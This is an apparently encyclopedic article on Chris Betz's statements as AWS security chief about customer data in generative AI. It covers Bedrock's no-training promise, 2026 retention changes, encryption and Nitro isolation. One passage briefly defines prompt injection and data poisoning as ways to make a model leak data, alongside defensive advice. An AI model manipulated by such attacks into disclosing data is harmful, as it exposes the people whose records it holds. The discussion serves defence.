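# Chris Betz on data protection and privacy in generative AI services

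## What Chris Betz told customers about their data

Chris Betz is the chief information security officer (CISO) of Google Cloud, responsible for protecting its systems and data. He held the same post at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing company, from August 2023 until mid-2025. He began his career in the US Air Force and the National Security Agency, and *Google Cloud’s New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses* (Poireault, 2026) lists later security jobs at Microsoft, Apple and the telecoms company CenturyLink. Immediately before AWS he was CISO of the bank Capital One, which had closed its own data centres and moved to the cloud, so he joined AWS as a former customer. He replaced CJ Moses, who became CISO of the parent company, Amazon. Amy Herzog succeeded Betz, and *Amy Herzog takes on AWS CISO role* (Targett, 2025) reported her appointment on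 4 June 2025. Betz joined Google the same year, and Google introduced him as Google Cloud's CISO on 15 June 2026.

Betz worked at AWS while businesses were deciding how much confidential information to give to generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. AWS sells access to such software, and Betz had to answer the executives who would approve or block its use. About a dozen interviews, blog posts and conference talks record what he told them about their data.

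### What companies were afraid of

A base model, or foundation model, is a large general-purpose AI model in the form that its maker, the model provider, supplies to all customers. A customer sends the model a prompt, which is text or other input, and receives a response. Useful prompts tend to contain private information. For example, a bank that wants a draft reply to a complaint has to include the complaint and probably the account history. A business can also fine-tune a model, which means training a copy of it further on the business's own records so that it does a particular job better. Customers can do both through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers base models from several providers.

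Either way, sensitive data travels to software that other people built and run. Companies worried that outsiders might read it on the way. They also had a newer worry, specific to machine learning, that the model provider might keep their prompts and train its next model on them. A competitor using that model could then benefit from what it had learned, or even see fragments of the original text in an answer. A speaker in an AWS discussion of security leadership recalled that some of the first chatbots had no security model, that data went out over the internet, and that everyone using a model shared in the resulting improvements. Many companies banned the tools for a while. AWS had a commercial interest in this account because it was selling an alternative to those chatbots, but the account describes the fear Betz heard from customers.

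The model provider and the operator of the environment could each misuse customers' data. AWS's *Securing generative AI*, a post on the company's security blog, advises customers to find out how a service stores, processes and shares what they enter, and how either party uses it. On Bedrock, AWS is the operator and the provider is often another company, so a promise about one does not cover the other.

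Under what AWS calls shared responsibility, AWS secures the cloud's infrastructure and customers secure what they build and store on it. TechSpective's *AWS Has A Mission To Elevate Cloud Security* (2024) reports that Betz went through this division at a briefing in June 2024. When the interviewer suggested that customers find the model hard to understand and apply, he agreed and pointed to AWS's efforts to educate them. The division matters for everything he said about data, because a company that connects its payroll records to an internal chatbot and lets every employee use it will expose salaries even if AWS keeps all of its promises.

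### From the first profile to "your data is your data"

Betz's earliest statements as AWS's security chief were general. In a 2023 profile for AWS's security blog, he named AI as the most dramatic recent change in his industry, but he discussed it mainly as a tool for security teams, useful for sifting through large volumes of threat reports. Speaking about data as a former customer, he said that anyone who relies on a partner for much of their security needs a lot of trust in that partner and has to keep watching how it protects sensitive data. He also repeated an AWS saying, "If you have access, you have responsibility," and added that the company works hard to limit such access. He did not discuss what happens to data that customers put into a generative AI service.

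By early 2024, customers' finance and technology chiefs were regularly asking Betz how to use generative AI securely. He described their questions in *AWS AI-Powered Security To ‘Accelerate’ Over Next Year*, an interview with CRN, a trade magazine that covers technology resellers. They worried about sensitive company data and unreliable answers. He gave them advice in a fixed order.

Betz told customers to start with their data, partly because a company gets the most value from a large language model when it uses its own data with the model, for instance to tune it for a particular job. He said AWS starts from the premise that "it's your data" and that Bedrock keeps to that premise: "We haven't changed anything under the covers." Many customers had to take huge quantities of records out of databases and S3, AWS's storage service, and bring them together with a model. Betz recommended PrivateLink,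 an AWS service that makes private connections between parts of a customer's system, so that they could keep control of the records while moving them.

Betz turned next to prompts. Once a model is running, people want to give it their most sensitive material, such as client and account details, because doing so improves the answers. A company therefore has to protect the data in each prompt and the response. This is a separate problem from protecting tuning data. Specialists assemble a tuning dataset once and can inspect it before using it, whereas an application's users send prompts all day, even if the company never tunes a model.

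Betz's third question was whether the response is trustworthy enough for its purpose. He said a language model's lifelike manner can become a problem when someone has to make a decision based on its output. He recommended Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, a set of filters that check both the prompts sent to a model and its responses. AWS had first needed such filters for its own AI projects, and he presented them as a starting point to which customers could add their own. This step is mostly about accuracy, but filtering responses can also protect privacy by removing personal details. In November 2023, Adam Selipsky, then AWS's chief executive, had given the example of a utility company removing personal information from summaries of customer calls.

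Betz followed the same order in an early 2024 interview published by the security news site Dark Reading, *AWS CISO: Pay Attention to How AI Uses Your Data* (Gross). Asked what customers worried about most, he replied that the conversation has to start with the idea that "your data is your data". He said companies should find out where their data is, how it is protected, and how the generative AI model uses it. Prompts again came second, with the example of a question about a particular transaction, which inevitably includes information about the people involved. He then connected the quality of answers to security. He argued that people need security so that they can trust their computer systems, and that bank customers who deal with an AI system have to trust it both to be right and to protect their information.

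"Your data is your data" is a slogan about ownership, but a company can own a document and still have signed a contract that lets a supplier learn from it. Betz's third question for customers, how the model uses their data, addresses this. In the interview, he suggested that customers ask the question but did not answer it for Bedrock.

### Why he thought the old controls would still work

Betz argued that companies did not need to rebuild their security from scratch for generative AI. "Models don't stand alone, they sit within an application," he told CRN. An application on AWS already has accounts, rules about which person or program may do what, and encrypted connections between its parts. Developers who build on AWS know these tools. If the model runs inside the same environment, they can apply the same controls to it and choose among Bedrock's models without building new controls for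 each one.

Betz told Cybersecurity Dive in March 2024 that AWS treated generative AI like any other technology. He said the essentials were consistent rules for governing data, identity and access management, and logs that let a company trace what happened. He was "not sure that the sky is falling" and called generative AI one tool in the toolbox.

The argument is a good one for many kinds of accidents. When a chatbot reveals personnel files to the wrong employee, someone has usually made the familiar mistake of giving the application wider access than its users have, and access rules can fix that. Logs also help, because a company that records who asked what can at least find out how far a leak went.

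The argument is weaker against attacks that work through the model itself. Gross asked Betz about several of these, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. An application with ordinary permissions can leak data this way, because the model has legitimate access to the data and the attacker only has to manipulate the model into revealing it. Betz cited AWS's long experience with AI and the intelligence it collects about attackers, but named no defence specific to either attack. Elsewhere in the conversation, he said that models are code, have weaknesses like other code, and belong in an environment with defences.

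Betz later gave more concrete advice in a 2025 podcast about AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. According to Computing's summary, *Why AWS doesn't let AI run the show (yet)*, he told companies to treat AI output like any other untrusted input and to keep access credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, separate from prompts. He also told them to test generated code in an isolated sandbox before using it, and to keep an audit trail of what an agent decided and how. The rule about credentials bears most directly on data, because a model cannot disclose a key it was never given, however an attacker words the request.

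Access rules control who can send a prompt to a model, but not what the company running the model does with the prompt after it arrives. Customers have to rely on the company's word, its contract and its technical design for that.

### Control, encryption and isolation

Betz spoke most fully about customers' data in June 2024, around re:Inforce, AWS's annual security conference. In an interview published on Amazon's news site, he said that the biggest concern he heard from customers exploring generative AI was how to protect their data and that of their end-customers. He answered that AWS had built privacy features into its AI infrastructure from the first day. He said that the Nitro System, the hardware and software that runs AWS's virtual servers, prevents anyone at AWS from accessing the data on them. He also said that Bedrock gives customers "full control" over the data they use to customise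 foundation models, and encrypts that data in transit and in storage.

Amazon presented the interview as Betz speaking in his own words, but parts of it are corporate prose. The claim that AWS's record in cloud security is "second to none" also appears, almost word for word, in a post he had signed two months earlier. If anything, this makes the statements more useful to customers, because lawyers and product teams are more likely to have reviewed them than a remark in conversation. The CRN and Dark Reading interviews are better evidence of what Betz personally stressed.

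At the conference, he told the audience that Nitro protects generative AI work by "isolating your AI data from AWS operators", according to TechTarget's *AWS touts security culture, AI protections at re:Inforce 2024* (2024). He repeated the claim in 2025, saying in CRN's *AWS CISO On Cybersecurity ‘Baked Into’ Chips, Security Services And Marketplace* that a workload on a Nitro-based server is "only accessible by you" and never by AWS. These claims about virtual servers are specific, and he made them more confidently than anything he said about models.

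His other statements from his last months at AWS add little on generative AI. On 14 February 2025 he announced the AWS Trust Center, a website collecting the company's documents on security, compliance and data protection, including its controls on staff access, according to AWS News Feed's *Introducing the AWS Trust Center* (2025). About a month later, in AWS's *Secure cloud innovation starts at re:Inforce 2025*, he mentioned generative AI only as one of the technologies that customers were adopting faster than their security teams found comfortable. He had been blunter in December 2024, when he told TechRadar, in *Everything starts with security*, that other companies had rushed to market with generative AI and that AWS's customers wanted to trust it as they trusted everything else AWS ran.

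### Data first for customers, culture first for AWS

Data protection can fairly be called the foundation of the AI security advice Betz gave customers. He put data first in both of the long interviews of early 2024, and in June he called it customers' biggest concern. He used the word "foundation" itself, however, for Guardrails and for the infrastructure underneath AWS's services.

When Betz explained why AWS itself was secure, he started with its culture. "At the end of the day, culture is at the root of it all," he said in his June 2024 keynote, as Pluralsight's *AWS re:Inforce* (2024) reports. He had made the same case in an April 2024 post for AWS's security blog. There he described a security team that reports directly to the chief executive, a weekly meeting of the company's leaders on security problems, and employees who raise an alarm even when they are unsure that anything is wrong.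 Product teams include trained "Security Guardians", and a reviewer can stop any release. He discussed encryption keys and Nitro only near the end. In January 2025, on a panel that AWS published as *Adapting Security Practices to the New Threat Landscape* (2025), he reasoned that every company he knew trained its people and bought tools, so culture was one of the major differences between them. He thought AI made culture more important because the technology changes faster than written procedures do, and somebody has to be willing to say that a procedure has missed a risk.

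The emphasis on culture was useful to AWS in competing with Microsoft, its main rival. Earlier in 2024 a US government review board had called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Betz cited the board's report in his April post, and after the June keynote reporters asked him whether he was inviting a comparison with Microsoft. He replied that he valued the report for starting a conversation about culture, and did not mention Microsoft.

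The two emphases are compatible. A customer with an AI project starting next month can list its data and decide who may use it, but it cannot acquire ten years of habits by then. The culture that AWS's executives describe also centers on customer data. On the January panel, Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said that developers should put their own physical safety first and the protection of customers' data second. The practical difference is that a customer can check its own data inventory but can only hear about AWS's culture.

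### Who promised not to train on customer data

Many companies wanted, above all, an assurance that nobody would use their data to train a base model, and AWS has given it repeatedly. InformationWeek's *Selipsky at AWS re:Invent on Securing Data in the GenAI World* reports that Selipsky said on stage in November 2023, months before Betz's long interviews, that customer data in Bedrock would not be used to train or improve base models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* says that the company neither shares inputs and outputs with model providers nor uses them to train base models. In June 2026, a year after Betz had left, the security research firm Securosis accused AWS of breaking this guarantee when it added new Anthropic models to Bedrock.

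In the interviews and posts described here, Betz did not promise that AWS does not train on customer data. He spoke of ownership, control, encryption and isolation from AWS's staff. A listener could reasonably infer the promise from these, and his remark that nothing had changed "under the covers" comes close to implying it, but none of these statements logically guarantees it. Encryption keeps out thieves and eavesdroppers, but a model has to process readable text, so whoever runs it could in principle keep a copy. Isolation from staff stops engineers from browsing records, but an automated training run can use those records without anyone looking at them. Control over the data used to customise a model concerns fine-tuning and does not settle what happens to everyday prompts.

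Betz tended to state the principle that customers own their data without saying what it meant for AWS's practices. His predecessor, Moses, began from the same principle in an interview in MENA Tech's *Securing the GenAI era* and went straight on to say that AWS therefore does not manually review that data.

Betz may not have mentioned the no-training policy in these interviews because Selipsky had already announced it and he took it as known. CRN and Dark Reading both published edited versions of longer conversations, and neither printed a question about training. The closest question came from Gross, who asked whether enterprises worried about what AI does with their internal data and their customers' data. Betz answered that companies must manage such data safely because it is "the lifeblood of their businesses". He may also have made the promise elsewhere, either in his frequent private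 meetings with customers or in his June 2024 keynote, which spent about three minutes on AWS's generative AI products, according to the chapter list AWS published with the video. The published interviews therefore don't prove that he never made the promise, but anyone who wants to hold AWS to it should quote Selipsky or the company's own terms rather than Betz.

Betz is not known to have given a comparable assurance about customers' data at Google. In his first *Cloud CISO Perspectives* newsletter there, Betz (2026) wrote about using AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

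## How Bedrock keeps customer data out of base models

AWS promises not to train base models on Bedrock customers' prompts and responses or pass them to model providers. Selipsky linked the promise about training to fine-tuning in his November 2023 speech. According to InformationWeek, he said a customer who tunes a model gets "a private copy" of it, and the copy "goes nowhere".

While Betz was in his post, AWS added a third promise, that Bedrock "doesn't store or log your prompts and completions" (completions are the model's responses). Willison (2024), a software developer, copied this wording into a public notebook on 5 December 2024. AWS still promises not to train on customer data for all of Bedrock. The promise about model providers had a gap in mid-2026, and the one about storage no longer holds for some of the newest models.

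### Contract, design and motive

AWS's public contract supports the no-training promise mainly by omitting Bedrock from the list of AI services whose content AWS may use for improvement. The list is in section 50 of the service terms, which limits this permission to the services named. Bedrock was not on the list when AWS revised the terms on 8 August 2025, shortly after Betz left, or in the version dated 11 May 2026. The clauses on Bedrock itself are more direct about fine-tuned models. The customer has "exclusive use" of its model, the model provider cannot access it, and AWS may access it only to run the service or obey the law. These clauses don't address training on everyday prompts as directly, so customers have to rely on AWS's documentation and product pages for that assurance.

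Bedrock runs models in AWS accounts that the model providers cannot access. An AWS account is a closed-off unit that holds one owner's systems and data. According to documentation quoted by an expert on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, the Bedrock team owns and runs one "Model Deployment Account" per provider in each Region (a group of data centres in one area). When a provider delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running and training it into that account. The provider therefore cannot see prompts, responses or Bedrock's logs. The design does not restrict AWS itself, which runs the accounts.

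The last reason to believe AWS is its commercial motive, which is inferred from how it earns money. Customers pay to use Bedrock, so AWS can profit from the service without collecting their text, and it would lose banks and hospitals as customers if it broke its promise. But AWS also has a reason to want the data, because it builds its own base models, the Nova and Titan families, and real business prompts would help improve them. It does collect content through several of its other AI services.

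A customer can check some of these supports more fully than others. It can read the whole contract, but has to reread it as it changes. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, had captured 26 versions by October 2026. The customer cannot enter a deployment account, but it can obtain outside auditors' reports on AWS's controls, which have covered Bedrock since 15 August 2023, according to AWS's *Data Protection and Responsible use of Amazon Bedrock in Switzerland*. It can also query Bedrock for the retention settings that apply to its account and to each model, though the response is still AWS's own statement. It can judge AWS's motive only from prices and past conduct. In *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock*, AWS concedes that terms and conditions "may not be sufficient assurance" and offers Bedrock's separation from model providers as the answer. That argument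 is reasonable, but it requires the customer to trust a separation that, unlike the contract, it cannot inspect.

### A disputed payment, step by step

A German bank, for example, might run a complaints tool in its own AWS account in the Frankfurt Region. A customer says she never made a €480 card payment to an electronics shop. When an employee opens the case, the tool writes a prompt containing the customer's name, the payment, her recent transactions and a question about whether to refund her.

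The prompt travels over an encrypted connection from the bank's account to Bedrock in Frankfurt. The bank has chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which runs in the deployment account that the Bedrock team keeps for Anthropic's models. The response goes back to the bank's tool. According to AWS's *Data retention* page as of late November 2026, AWS retains neither the prompt nor the response for this model, whatever setting the customer has chosen. Under the service terms, AWS may tell Anthropic about the bank's use of the model, but may not include the bank's content. The bank's own tool may well save the exchange in the case file, and the bank then has to protect that copy.

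The model does not retain the complaint either. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Answering a prompt uses the weights without changing them. Her complaint could affect a base model only if somebody saved the text and used it in a later training run, so storage rules matter even to a customer who mainly worries about training.

Some months later, the bank wants responses that follow its own past decisions. It puts 20,000 closed disputes in S3 storage in its own account and starts a fine-tuning job on a model that Bedrock allows customers to tune. According to an AWS Community contributor, an account belonging to the Bedrock service directs the job, while the training runs in the model deployment account and reads the files from the customer's account through a dedicated network connection.

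Selipsky's private copy protects customers from one another because the training changes only the copy's weights. The base model stays as it was, and only the bank may use the tuned copy. A rival bank that calls the base model after the training uses the same weights as before.

Even with a private copy, AWS could in principle keep the 20,000 cases and train something else on them. To address this, AWS states in *Encryption of custom models* that it uses fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning, does not share it with third parties, and does not store it in Bedrock after the job is complete. The original files stay in the bank's storage for as long as the bank wants them. AWS stores the tuned model, encrypted, until the bank deletes it.

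But AWS warns on the same page that tuned models "can replay some of the fine tuning data" in their responses. A trainee at the bank might ask for a sample refusal letter and receive one containing a real customer's name and dispute. The bank can control who uses the tuned model, but it cannot hide particular cases from those users, because the weights don't store cases as separate records that could each have their own permissions. AWS advises filtering out confidential information before training. A bank that forgot to do this has to delete the model, clean the data and train again.

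### What AWS keeps, and for how long

Bedrock already had automated abuse detection when Betz left. Under the August 2025 terms, AWS could scan for harmful content and report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities. That wording was the same in May 2026. AWS then rewrote it three times in four months, according to the versions archived by ConductAtlas (2026).

On 1 June 2026, AWS gave itself permission to store any Bedrock customer's inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations of its own or the model providers' rules. On 9 June, the day Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock, AWS limited this storage to models that it names on a web page. But it also extended its right to review stored text, which had covered child abuse material, to any potential violation. A new clause required customers using certain Anthropic models to agree that AWS could transfer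 their content to Anthropic. In the launch post, which Securosis quoted, AWS warned customers who opted in that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The terms of 1 September no longer included the transfer clause, according to a later comparison by ConductAtlas.

For almost three months, then, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only by allowing the data sharing that AWS had promised would not happen. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* said the required setting let Bedrock "retain and share your inference data with model providers". This shows what customers permitted, but not how much text, if any, AWS sent to Anthropic. On 10 August, while the transfer clause was still in force, AWS's product page said Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers", so a customer who checked only that page would have missed the exception.

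AWS now reviews traffic for abuse itself, under rules that depend on the model. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, it keeps every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Automated systems search them for abuse, and AWS staff may read what those systems flag. Bedrock rejects requests to these models unless the customer has opted in. For OpenAI's models, except four open-weight ones, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If a company has never chosen a retention setting, each model's default applies, so AWS can keep the company's flagged prompts to an OpenAI model without anyone there having decided to allow it.

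If the German bank moved its complaints tool from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2, AWS would keep the customer's name and transactions for up to a month, and an AWS employee might read them. Some large customers are exempt through the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program, but AWS promises this only until 31 December 2026 in the European edition of its abuse-detection page. AWS plans to let these customers hold the retained text in their own storage, under their own encryption keys.

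A bank that wants no retention can set its account to "none", and Bedrock will then refuse any request to a model that requires storage. Administrators can impose the setting on a whole organisation, but it applies one Region at a time, so setting it in Frankfurt does not cover Ireland. Developers can misread a similar option in one of Bedrock's request interfaces, which turns off response storage. AWS cautions that using this option does not guarantee zero retention, because a model may still require a copy for safety review.

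AWS writes that it does not share content with model providers "today", but accounts that accepted sharing in the summer keep that setting unless someone changes it. AWS recommends moving to the newer setting, which permits review by AWS alone. This is sensible because an account on the old setting has already agreed to sharing if AWS ever brings it back.

None of these retention terms permits training. In the June terms, AWS limited its use of the stored text to detecting violations. Anything transferred to Anthropic would have come under Anthropic's own data processing agreement, so customers would have needed to trust Anthropic's promise as well as AWS's.

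Two further exceptions depend on the customer's choices, and there is no sign that AWS changed either default after Betz left. Logging is off by default. If the bank turns it on, full prompts and responses go to storage in the bank's own account, and one of the two destinations keeps them indefinitely unless the bank sets a limit, according to study notes on Barking Iguana, a technical blog. That copy could easily last longer than any that AWS holds.

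The customer's other choice is whether to enable cross-Region inference, which sends requests to wherever there is capacity, either within an area such as the EU or worldwide. AWS's *Security*, a guide to one of its application kits, states that Bedrock traffic "will not leave your Region", which is true only if the customer has not enabled this feature. Under the storage rules of 2026, when a model requires retention, AWS stores the text in the Region that processed the request, so the choice can now also affect where text is stored.

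### Services that learn from customers by default

AWS acknowledges in its privacy guidance that "a small number" of its services transfer customer data to improve those services. Several of them are AI services, and AWS uses their customers' content unless the customers object.

| Service | May AWS use content for improvement? | When this applied |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | No | August 2025 and June 2026 terms |
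| Comprehend, Lex, Polly, Rekognition, Textract, Transcribe, Translate, CodeGuru Profiler | Yes, unless the customer opts out | Since at least July 2020 |
| AWS Transform | Yes, unless the customer opts out | Since at least August 2025 |
| Amazon Q Developer, free tier | Yes, unless the user opts out | August 2025 and May 2026 terms |
| AWS FinOps Agent (preview) | Yes, unless the customer opts out | Added June 2026 |
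| Kiro, free and individual paid plans | Yes, unless the user opts out | October 2026 documentation |
| Kiro, enterprise plan | No | October 2026 documentation |

The services in the second row perform tasks such as transcribing speech, translating text and reading scanned documents, so they handle material as private as a Bedrock prompt. In July 2020, AWS began letting organisations opt out all their accounts with a single policy (AWS, 2020); before that, customers had to contact support. When a customer opts out, AWS deletes the copies of their content it had kept to improve its AI services, according to its *AI services opt-out policies*. Until then, it may store that content outside the Region the customer chose. It may use personal data to improve the service that processed it, but only non-personal data to improve its AI technology more widely. ConductAtlas recorded that the opt-out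 was still in AWS's terms of 13 October 2026.

Amazon's promise about Bedrock does not extend to all users of its coding assistants. Developers give these tools source code, which may contain trade secrets or samples of customer records. For Amazon Q Developer's free tier, AWS expressly reserves the right to train machine-learning models on content that contains no personal data. Kiro, a newer assistant, has similar rules. According to Kiro's *Data protection*, as updated on 23 October 2026, AWS may use the questions, code and responses of free users and individual paying subscribers, but not enterprise users, for purposes that include model training. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that in May 2026 AWS also gained the right to store free users' inputs for up to 60 days to detect abuse.

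Kiro runs on Bedrock, and AWS promises not to train on content that passes through Bedrock. A question typed into Kiro's free version may still become training data, because AWS can collect the same text through Kiro itself. Suppose a developer at the German bank signs in to Kiro with a personal login and pastes in some payment code. AWS stores the content in Northern Virginia. The bank's opt-out policy probably does not help, because under the terms, people who use personal logins have to opt out separately in the product. The developer has to do this in Kiro's settings.

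Customers can also confuse the Claude models on Bedrock with Claude Platform on AWS, a similarly named service that AWS has sold since May 2026. Customers who use Claude Platform on AWS agree that Anthropic will process their content outside AWS, in a location Anthropic chooses. The Bedrock promise about model providers does not apply to this service, even though Anthropic makes the models and the charges come through AWS in both cases.

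### Testing "under the covers"

In early 2024, Betz told CRN that AWS had not changed anything "under the covers", referring to "things like Bedrock". For Bedrock, his remark fits the documentation that AWS was publishing by the end of that year, but it does not offer the same assurance about every AI product the company sells. At least eight AWS services had been able to use customers' content by default since 2020 or earlier. Nothing had changed for those services either, but they could still use the content of customers who had not opted out.

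Betz's principle that customers own their data does not help here either, because AWS's terms define the material it may use for improvement as part of "Your Content".

The changes to Bedrock came about a year after Betz left, and he made no promise about models that did not yet exist. But his remark is now a poor guide to choosing among those newer models. A company that wants to know what happens to its prompts should check the retention rule for each model it uses.

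## Encryption and isolation from AWS staff

The encryption that Betz described in June 2024 mainly protects data from outsiders, such as someone tapping a cable or stealing a disk. The isolation he described is meant to protect it from AWS employees.

### Encryption, keys and the private connection

Encryption in transit protects a prompt from anyone who intercepts traffic between the customer's application and Bedrock. The two ends use a standard protocol called TLS to agree on a temporary key when they connect, so an eavesdropper captures only scrambled text.

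Encryption at rest protects stored copies, such as fine-tuning files, tuned models and logs, so a thief who takes a disk cannot read it without the key. It does not stop an employee whose account has permission to open the files, because the storage service decrypts them for any authorised user. It also does not protect a prompt that AWS never stores.

A customer can also control the encryption keys. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds the keys, and the customer sets rules on which people and programs may use them. An intruder who gains access to the storage but not to the key can't read the files. The customer can stop all use of a tuned model by disabling its key. But AWS runs KMS, and the customer has to let Bedrock use the key whenever Bedrock needs the data.

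Betz recommended PrivateLink for bringing stored data to the model. It connects the company's private network directly to Bedrock, avoiding the public internet. Without such a connection, the application needs internet access, which an attacker who breaks in could also use to remove stolen files. Betz told CRN that PrivateLink helps provide "an encrypted connection", but the encryption comes from TLS. Poolside, which makes AI models, says in its instructions for using Bedrock that TLS 1.2 or higher encrypts the traffic and PrivateLink keeps it off the internet.

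Bedrock has two endpoints, the network addresses to which applications send requests. PrivateLink, which provides a private route for those requests, supported the older endpoint first, and AWS (2026) announced support for the newer one on 12 February 2026. A company whose developers use both endpoints should check that requests to each go through PrivateLink.

### Why the model has to see the text

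A language model converts the words of a prompt into numbers and calculates with them. It cannot do this with encrypted text, so Bedrock has to decrypt each prompt before the model can answer it. TLS, the customer's storage key and PrivateLink therefore don't hide the prompt from the computer running the model.

AWS encrypts the memory of its newer servers. In his keynote, Betz said that Graviton4, a processor AWS designed, also encrypts its high-speed connections to memory and other devices, according to TechTarget. This encryption protects against someone in the data centre who attaches a probe to the circuit board or removes a memory chip. It does not protect against software running on the server, because the processor decrypts data to use it. An administrator who could log in with full privileges could therefore copy prompts out of memory. Whether AWS staff can read a prompt during processing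 depends on whether any of them can log in to the server.

### How Nitro removes the login

Cloud companies use software called a hypervisor to divide each physical server into several virtual ones. Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, explains in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. Customers on such a system depend on the cloud company to choose its administrators well and to watch them.

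AWS launched Nitro in 2017 to remove that kind of access from EC2, its service for renting virtual servers. It moved storage, networking and overall control of the machine onto separate circuit boards called Nitro Cards. A security chip protects the server's built-in software from unauthorised changes. The remaining hypervisor does little more than allocate memory and processor time, and has no command line or remote login.

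AWS staff maintain the servers through a limited set of administrative interfaces, none of which can return a customer's data, and AWS logs every request. Each employee's permission to use an interface covers particular machines and expires quickly. It also has a quota, which limits how many servers a malicious employee could disrupt.

One drawback of the design is that AWS's engineers cannot investigate some rare faults on the live server where they occur, because nobody can log in to it. AWS explains in its paper on Nitro's security that they have to reproduce the fault on separate hardware with the customer's help. A company with a hidden login would not need to do this, so the arrangement makes AWS's claim that nobody can log in somewhat more believable, although AWS is also the source for the arrangement. AWS has also written the restrictions on operator access into its service terms,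 so a secret way in would put it in breach of contract.

### What Betz's claim covered

Betz's keynote sentence about "isolating your AI data from AWS operators" closely follows a post that two AWS engineers published about two months earlier. AWSInsider (2024) reported on the post on 16 April 2024. Parts of Betz's interview with Amazon also match the post almost word for word, including the statement that privacy features were built in "from day one". The post is therefore a good guide to what he meant.

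AWS says in the post that no Amazon employee can access a customer's Nitro-based server or the data the customer sends to the server's AI chips. This covers servers with AWS's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, and several types with graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models. A hospital that rents one of these GPU servers to run its own model would get this protection.

AWS's Bedrock team operates the servers that run Bedrock's models, and customers don't rent them. Nitro prevents the staff who maintain EC2 from entering a rented server, but whoever rents an ordinary EC2 server can normally log in to it. For Bedrock, the renter is another part of AWS, so Nitro alone was not enough to show that nobody at AWS could read a Bedrock prompt.

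Betz kept to this distinction in the Amazon interview, where he made the no-access claim only about EC2 servers and spoke of control and encryption for Bedrock. The keynote sentence was less precise, because "your AI data" could easily include prompts sent to Bedrock.

AWS's later account of Bedrock supports the narrower reading. In December 2025, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* said that under Bedrock's baseline security, each operator could reach only the systems needed for an assigned task, for as long as the task required, and that AWS logged and audited any access to systems that held customer data. These sensible controls limit and record access but do not make it impossible. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* also told customers that automated abuse detection involved no human access to their text. This was a promise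 about AWS's conduct that customers could not confirm from the design of the servers.

The December 2025 post describes Mantle, a new engine for running Bedrock's models that AWS built to exclude operators, as Nitro does. Mantle has no remote-login tools and accepts only software that AWS has signed and verified. Prompts stay encrypted until they reach Mantle, and according to AWS, no operator from AWS, the customer or the model provider can read them there. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that both endpoints now use Mantle, so the design applies to every Bedrock model. Betz's keynote claim therefore fits Bedrock better now than when he made it.

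AWS describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", subject to its rules on detecting abuse. Under those rules, AWS staff may read flagged prompts and responses from the Claude Fable models and review images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. They don't have to log in to Mantle to see the flagged content, because Bedrock has already saved a copy of it.

### Protecting data from the customer's own staff

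Nitro's basic protection does not restrict the customer's own administrators, who can log in to the servers their company rents. In 2020, AWS introduced Nitro Enclaves for customers who want to exclude them too. An enclave is an isolated environment that the customer creates from part of a rented server. It has its own memory and processor cores but no permanent storage or remote login.

An insurer might use a Nitro Enclave to run a small language model on medical claims. It encrypts the claims with a key in KMS and sets a rule that only one approved program may use the key. When the enclave starts, the Nitro System measures the software inside it, producing a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Nitro signs the measurement, and the enclave sends it to KMS with a request to decrypt the claims. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with the insurer's rule.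 If they match, the enclave can decrypt the claims and process them. If an administrator has added code that copies the claims elsewhere, the measurement won't match and KMS will reject the request.

This check, called attestation, identifies the software that is running but doesn't establish that it is safe. A program that writes every claim to a log will pass if the insurer has approved it. Attestation also gives the insurer stronger assurance about its own administrators than about AWS, because AWS designed the hardware that signs the measurement and runs the service that checks it.

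### From ordinary processors to AI chips

Nitro Enclaves could not run large generative AI models at a useful speed. "Currently, Nitro Enclaves operate only in the CPU," Betz said in the keynote, and large models need GPUs or other accelerators. A company could attest a small model in an enclave, but it had to run a large one on a server that its own administrators might be able to enter.

Betz described a plan to connect the encrypted process to accelerators and GPUs, so that a customer could load sensitive data into an AI chip while keeping it from the customer's own operators. AWS had published this plan in the April post, which named Trainium2 (AWS's next AI chip) and servers based on Nvidia's forthcoming Blackwell GPUs. AWS also wanted to encrypt the links between chips in a server, since a large model is often split across several chips.

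AWS released the main part, EC2 instance attestation, on 23 September 2025, after Betz had left. It lets customers verify the software on an entire virtual server, including servers with AI chips and GPUs. AWS (2025) acknowledged that customers could already configure a server to shut out their own administrators, but had no way to verify that a particular server was configured this way. A customer now builds an approved system image containing all the software the server will start with. A security component called NitroTPM measures what starts, and KMS can withhold the key if the measurement does not match the approved image.

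DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of an AWS conference talk, calls these "enclave-like features". The description fits because AWS extended attestation to whole GPU servers and is not known to have made Enclaves themselves run on GPUs. For the hospital with its own model, the practical result is close to what Betz described. But attestation does not encrypt the links between chips, so a customer who needs that encryption has to confirm that the particular type of server provides it.

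Bedrock benefits indirectly from the same attestation, because AWS uses it within Mantle to check the systems that handle model weights and prompts. In its post on Mantle, AWS offers customers attestation for their own EC2 servers but does not describe any way for them to check Mantle's measurements. Unlike the hospital, which can make its key depend on the result of a check, a Bedrock customer has to accept that AWS performed one.

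### NCC Group's review of the design

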